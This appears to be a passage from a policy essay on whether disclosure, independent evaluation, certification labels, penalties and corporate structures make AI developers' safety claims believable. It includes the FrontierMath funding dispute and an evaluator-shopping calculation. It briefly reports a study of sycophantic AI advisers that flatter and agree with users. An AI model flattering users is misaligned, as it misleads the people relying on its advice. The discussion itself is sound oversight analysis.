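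The Axios article of 6 December makes the assurance of "no immediate threat" look narrower than it first sounded. Its sources said the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, the assurance would be true but would depend partly on nobody trying. NIST has promised to publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, and its dates will give the public a better idea of the danger than anything the companies have disclosed.

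## Whether disclosure, outside evaluation or binding commitments raise belief

A British agency confirmed the cryptography discovery, which gave people who distrusted AI companies another source, but they could not tell whether the agency had done its own check. Better institutions might provide such checks routinely, so that belief in a safety claim depended less on who made it. They could make speakers disclose their interests, have outsiders test the claims, or punish companies for false ones.

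Disclosure, outside evaluation and binding commitments could each make people believe a safety claim more without making it more reliable. The claim becomes more reliable when the developer becomes less likely to call an unsafe system safe. If listeners believe this has happened when it hasn't, they become easier to mislead.

### Disclosing an interest

Disclosure is supposed to help listeners judge how much to discount a claim. It also takes little effort, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it.

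*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. One person estimated the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, using advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when the estimators did not know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew went about $6 below the advice instead of $3, but that did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate.

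Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated more because they felt morally free to do so after warning people, while others expected listeners to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), they found that people corrected for bias better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. The doctors in Kesselheim's study likewise discounted company-funded trials most in comparison with publicly funded ones.

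Disclosure sometimes works. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment, clients who knew that a consultant was biased discounted the advice heavily, perhaps too heavily. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, and Chung and Harbaugh's clients knew exactly what the consultant earned from each project. Feedback, sanctions and professional norms might also help outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, concluded from a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. AI companies also compete, but their customers can rarely find out whether a rating of catastrophic risk was accurate.

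Disclosure would add little to most AI safety claims, because the developer's interest is already obvious. Disclosure is more useful when the interest is hidden, as Monsanto's was in the glyphosate review.

A warning can also lower people's opinion of a source without much reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom read that the AI system advising them was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users. The warning lowered their ratings of the system's trustworthiness and objectivity by up to about 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. The Dutch psychiatrists who said that companies influence research, and then ignored a funding disclosure, behaved similarly.

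Being open may also make speakers less trusted. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. It also cites research on news articles with detailed notes about how journalists had used AI. Readers said they wanted the detail, which made them check sources more but reduced their trust and their subscriptions. A careful regulator would want more checking, but a company that loses customers by disclosing has a reason to disclose less.

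### Support for outside evaluation

Outside evaluation replaces the developer's word with that of someone who gains less from a favourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that, if their conflicts of interest are managed, evaluators have a strong incentive to be accurate because their whole business depends on their reputation.

In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 89% of Americans supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before companies deployed them, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. These questions offered no "unsure" option, though, and about a third of the same respondents were unsure about the motives behind companies' proposed rules.

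The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that month, did let people say they were unsure. It found that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Required government review was preferred by 65%, and voluntary review by 22%. Support is therefore broad, but probably softer than 89% suggests.

People can also want a review without believing its result. Gillespie and colleagues asked people in 47 countries whether each of eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system, and on average 83% said yes. Assurance by an independent third party came last at 74%, compared with 84% for laws and policies on responsible use and 82% for clear accountability when something goes wrong. KPMG, which part-funded the study, sells assurance services, so the low score for third parties is more credible than a high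 one would have been.

### Certification labels

Experiments on certification labels come closer to testing whether outside approval changes belief. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems before and after learning that the systems had earned a label. Trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as choosing music. Because each person gave both ratings, some may have raised the second because they guessed what the researchers expected.

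De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, showed a certification label to some people and not to others. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people, mostly in Britain, the label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. A small developer that could not afford certification might therefore lose trust even if its system was just as safe.

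However, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that trust seals generally made no difference, except that they raised trust among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants in de Almeida's largest experiment read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, which may have given them a reason to trust the issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions that such mixed results may also arise because labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy.

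The issuer's identity matters independently of the certification process. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch described the same process to 404 British adults but varied who carried it out.

| Certifier | Average approval, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

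The government received reliably higher approval than the two commercial options, but a paid auditor received no higher approval than a company certifying itself. This fits the motive account, since both the auditor and the company want to make money. But some participants may not have understood the difference. In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted the government to award the label, 37% a non-governmental organisation, and 5% a company.

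De Almeida's labels raised trust in fictional systems that nobody had audited. If real labels work the same way, a careless evaluator's label could raise trust as much as a careful one's. Some of the people Scharowski et al. interviewed worried that a label might encourage "blind trust".

Seeing a system fail can correct such trust. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of an experiment with 644 people, participants initially trusted a certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant with it. After they had used it to identify bacterial infestations, its actual reliability mattered most, and errors disappointed people more if the system was certified. People who read that a model has a low risk of causing a catastrophe have no similar experience to check the claim against.

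### Who pays the evaluator

When an outside evaluator makes the safety claim, the question of motive shifts from the developer to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A listener who was 70% confident that a system was safe should become 91% confident when it passes. But if the developer can quietly try three such evaluators and publish any pass, an unsafe system will get at least one pass 49% of the time, assuming the evaluators err independently, and the listener should be only 83% confident. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill similarly feared that unlicensed evaluators would compete to be lenient.

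The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned their auditors, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and randomly rechecked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The reform changed several things at once, so the study does not isolate the effect of payment, but it shows that better arrangements can make an evaluator's reports more reliable and even improve the behaviour they describe.

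A well-known dispute in AI over who funded an evaluation concerned a test of ability rather than safety. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. The result was impressive partly because an outside organisation, Epoch AI, had created the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test's development and that Epoch's contract had kept it from saying so earlier.

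The funding became widely known after one of Epoch's contractors complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the contractor wrote that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

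Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI also owned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Besiroglu had mentioned a set of withheld questions as a safeguard, but bruce pointed out on another forum, in *bruce's shortform*, that the set did not exist yet.

None of this proves that OpenAI trained its model on the questions, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. Epoch also published a less flattering result in April 2025, when the public version of o3 scored only about 10%, though that version was set up differently and the questions had changed. Epoch's work may have been sound throughout, but people who took it for an independent test in December 2024 gave OpenAI's score more credit than they had reason to.

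### Access and the right to publish

Evaluators who take no money from developers still need access to the developers' models and records. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify restricting access. These reasons can be genuine, but the restrictions also give a company some control over what an evaluator finds. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication when METR reviewed its risk report, though it did not.

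A government evaluator does not depend on a company's money, but politicians may control what it publishes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing centre. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that, days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

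Unpublished tests cannot help the public decide what to believe. If officials later published only selected results, readers would have to consider why they had chosen those. There is still a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. Even if unpublished, CAISI's tests might make models safer if companies fixed the problems they found.

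Evaluators also depend on company staff being free to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

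The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information even when its staff work with an evaluator. Whichever account is true, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. METR could then learn less and still publish a report that looked as thorough as before.

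California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it does little for employees in a dispute over what they told an evaluator.

### Making a false assurance unprofitable

A costly signal is a statement or action that people find believable because someone who was bluffing would have too much to lose from it. *Unspectacular Feed* contrasts such signals with conventional ones, such as labels people award themselves, which are reliable only if others punish misuse. The losses have to fall mainly on those making false claims, so an expensive launch event is not evidence of safety if safe and unsafe companies can equally afford it.

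Suppose an assurance is worth $200 million to a company because it lets the company release a model sooner. Regulators would catch a quarter of false assurances but also wrongly punish 2% of true ones. The table shows what a company would gain on average, in millions of dollars, under different penalties.

| Penalty | Gain from a true assurance | Gain from a false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
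| $1 million | About 200 | About 200 |
| $1 billion | 180 | −50 |
| $15 billion | −100 | −3,550 |

With a penalty of $1 billion, only a company that believed its model was safe would give the assurance. If that lowered b, the chance that a company with an unsafe model gives the assurance, from 0.8 to 0.1, a listener who began 70% confident of safety should become 96% confident instead of 74% after hearing it. b would not fall to zero, because a company can sincerely believe that an unsafe model is safe. With a penalty of $15 billion, even a company with a safe model would keep quiet, and the public would learn nothing from its silence.

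Penalties can also discourage testing. If the law punishes only companies that knew their claims were false, a company that expects a bad result may prefer not to test. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by also requiring the tests.

### What the law already does

California's law already prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter the company in the example. Investors can also sue developers listed on a stock exchange over false statements that affect the share price. These lawsuits could cost a developer far more, but investors have to show that it knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

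Fines under the European Union's AI Act come closer to the useful range. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, including for giving it misleading information. For Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $30 billion in the spring, the maximum would be $900 million, just enough to deter the company in the example. But this fine is for misleading the Commission, so a company could still mislead the public with a vague reassurance.

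Ordinary liability law makes companies pay for harm rather than for false statements, which is a weaker deterrent when the harm is a rare disaster. If a company gained $200 million from an unsafe model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the damages would have to exceed $4 billion to outweigh the gain. A large developer could pay that, but a small one might go bankrupt, and some catastrophes would cost more than any company owns. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a favourable audit could help a company in court, so liability also gives companies a reason to buy audits. A company buying one for that purpose might prefer a lenient auditor.

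A power to block releases works differently, because the developer has to convince someone who can demand evidence before the public is exposed. Drug regulators have this power, and 81% of Verasight's respondents wanted the federal government to be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk. But officials can have their own motives, and when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, observers could not tell whether it acted out of fear of the model or dislike of the company.

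Congress has not yet given the US government a general power of this kind. The news site Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Commitment | In law in December 2026 | Only proposed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | General negligence and product liability law; new EU rules treating software as a product apply to products sold after 9 December | The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
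| Penalties for misleading safety claims | California's law; investor lawsuits; EU fines for misleading the Commission | Stronger federal penalties would need a new law |
| Outside evaluation | California makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would require independent audits; the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies |
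| Power to block a model | The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one; US export controls can cut off foreign users | The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts; MONITOR would require approval before release |

These laws can make companies more careful without making the public more trusting, because penalties cannot reassure people who do not know about them. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country.

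### Company structures

Some AI companies have tried to weaken the profit motive through their legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of such a company for neglecting its public purpose, so members of the public harmed by a dangerous model could not sue on those grounds.

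Both companies have added stronger arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the board, although the company explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 that directors of its commercial arm would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, in safety and security decisions. That promise is more specific and a public official can enforce it, but outsiders will find it hard to tell what directors considered when they approved a release.

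OpenAI's history shows how such a structure can fail. The company once capped investors' returns, then removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to overrule commercial interests, but it could not keep the company running without the people whose shares and jobs depended on those interests.

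Structures like these probably do little to make the public believe safety claims either. Americans in Fathom's survey trusted nonprofits barely more than technology companies, and a public benefit corporation is harder to recognise than a nonprofit. Investors and regulators, who read company charters, may trust these structures more, but they are better able to notice when a company changes them.
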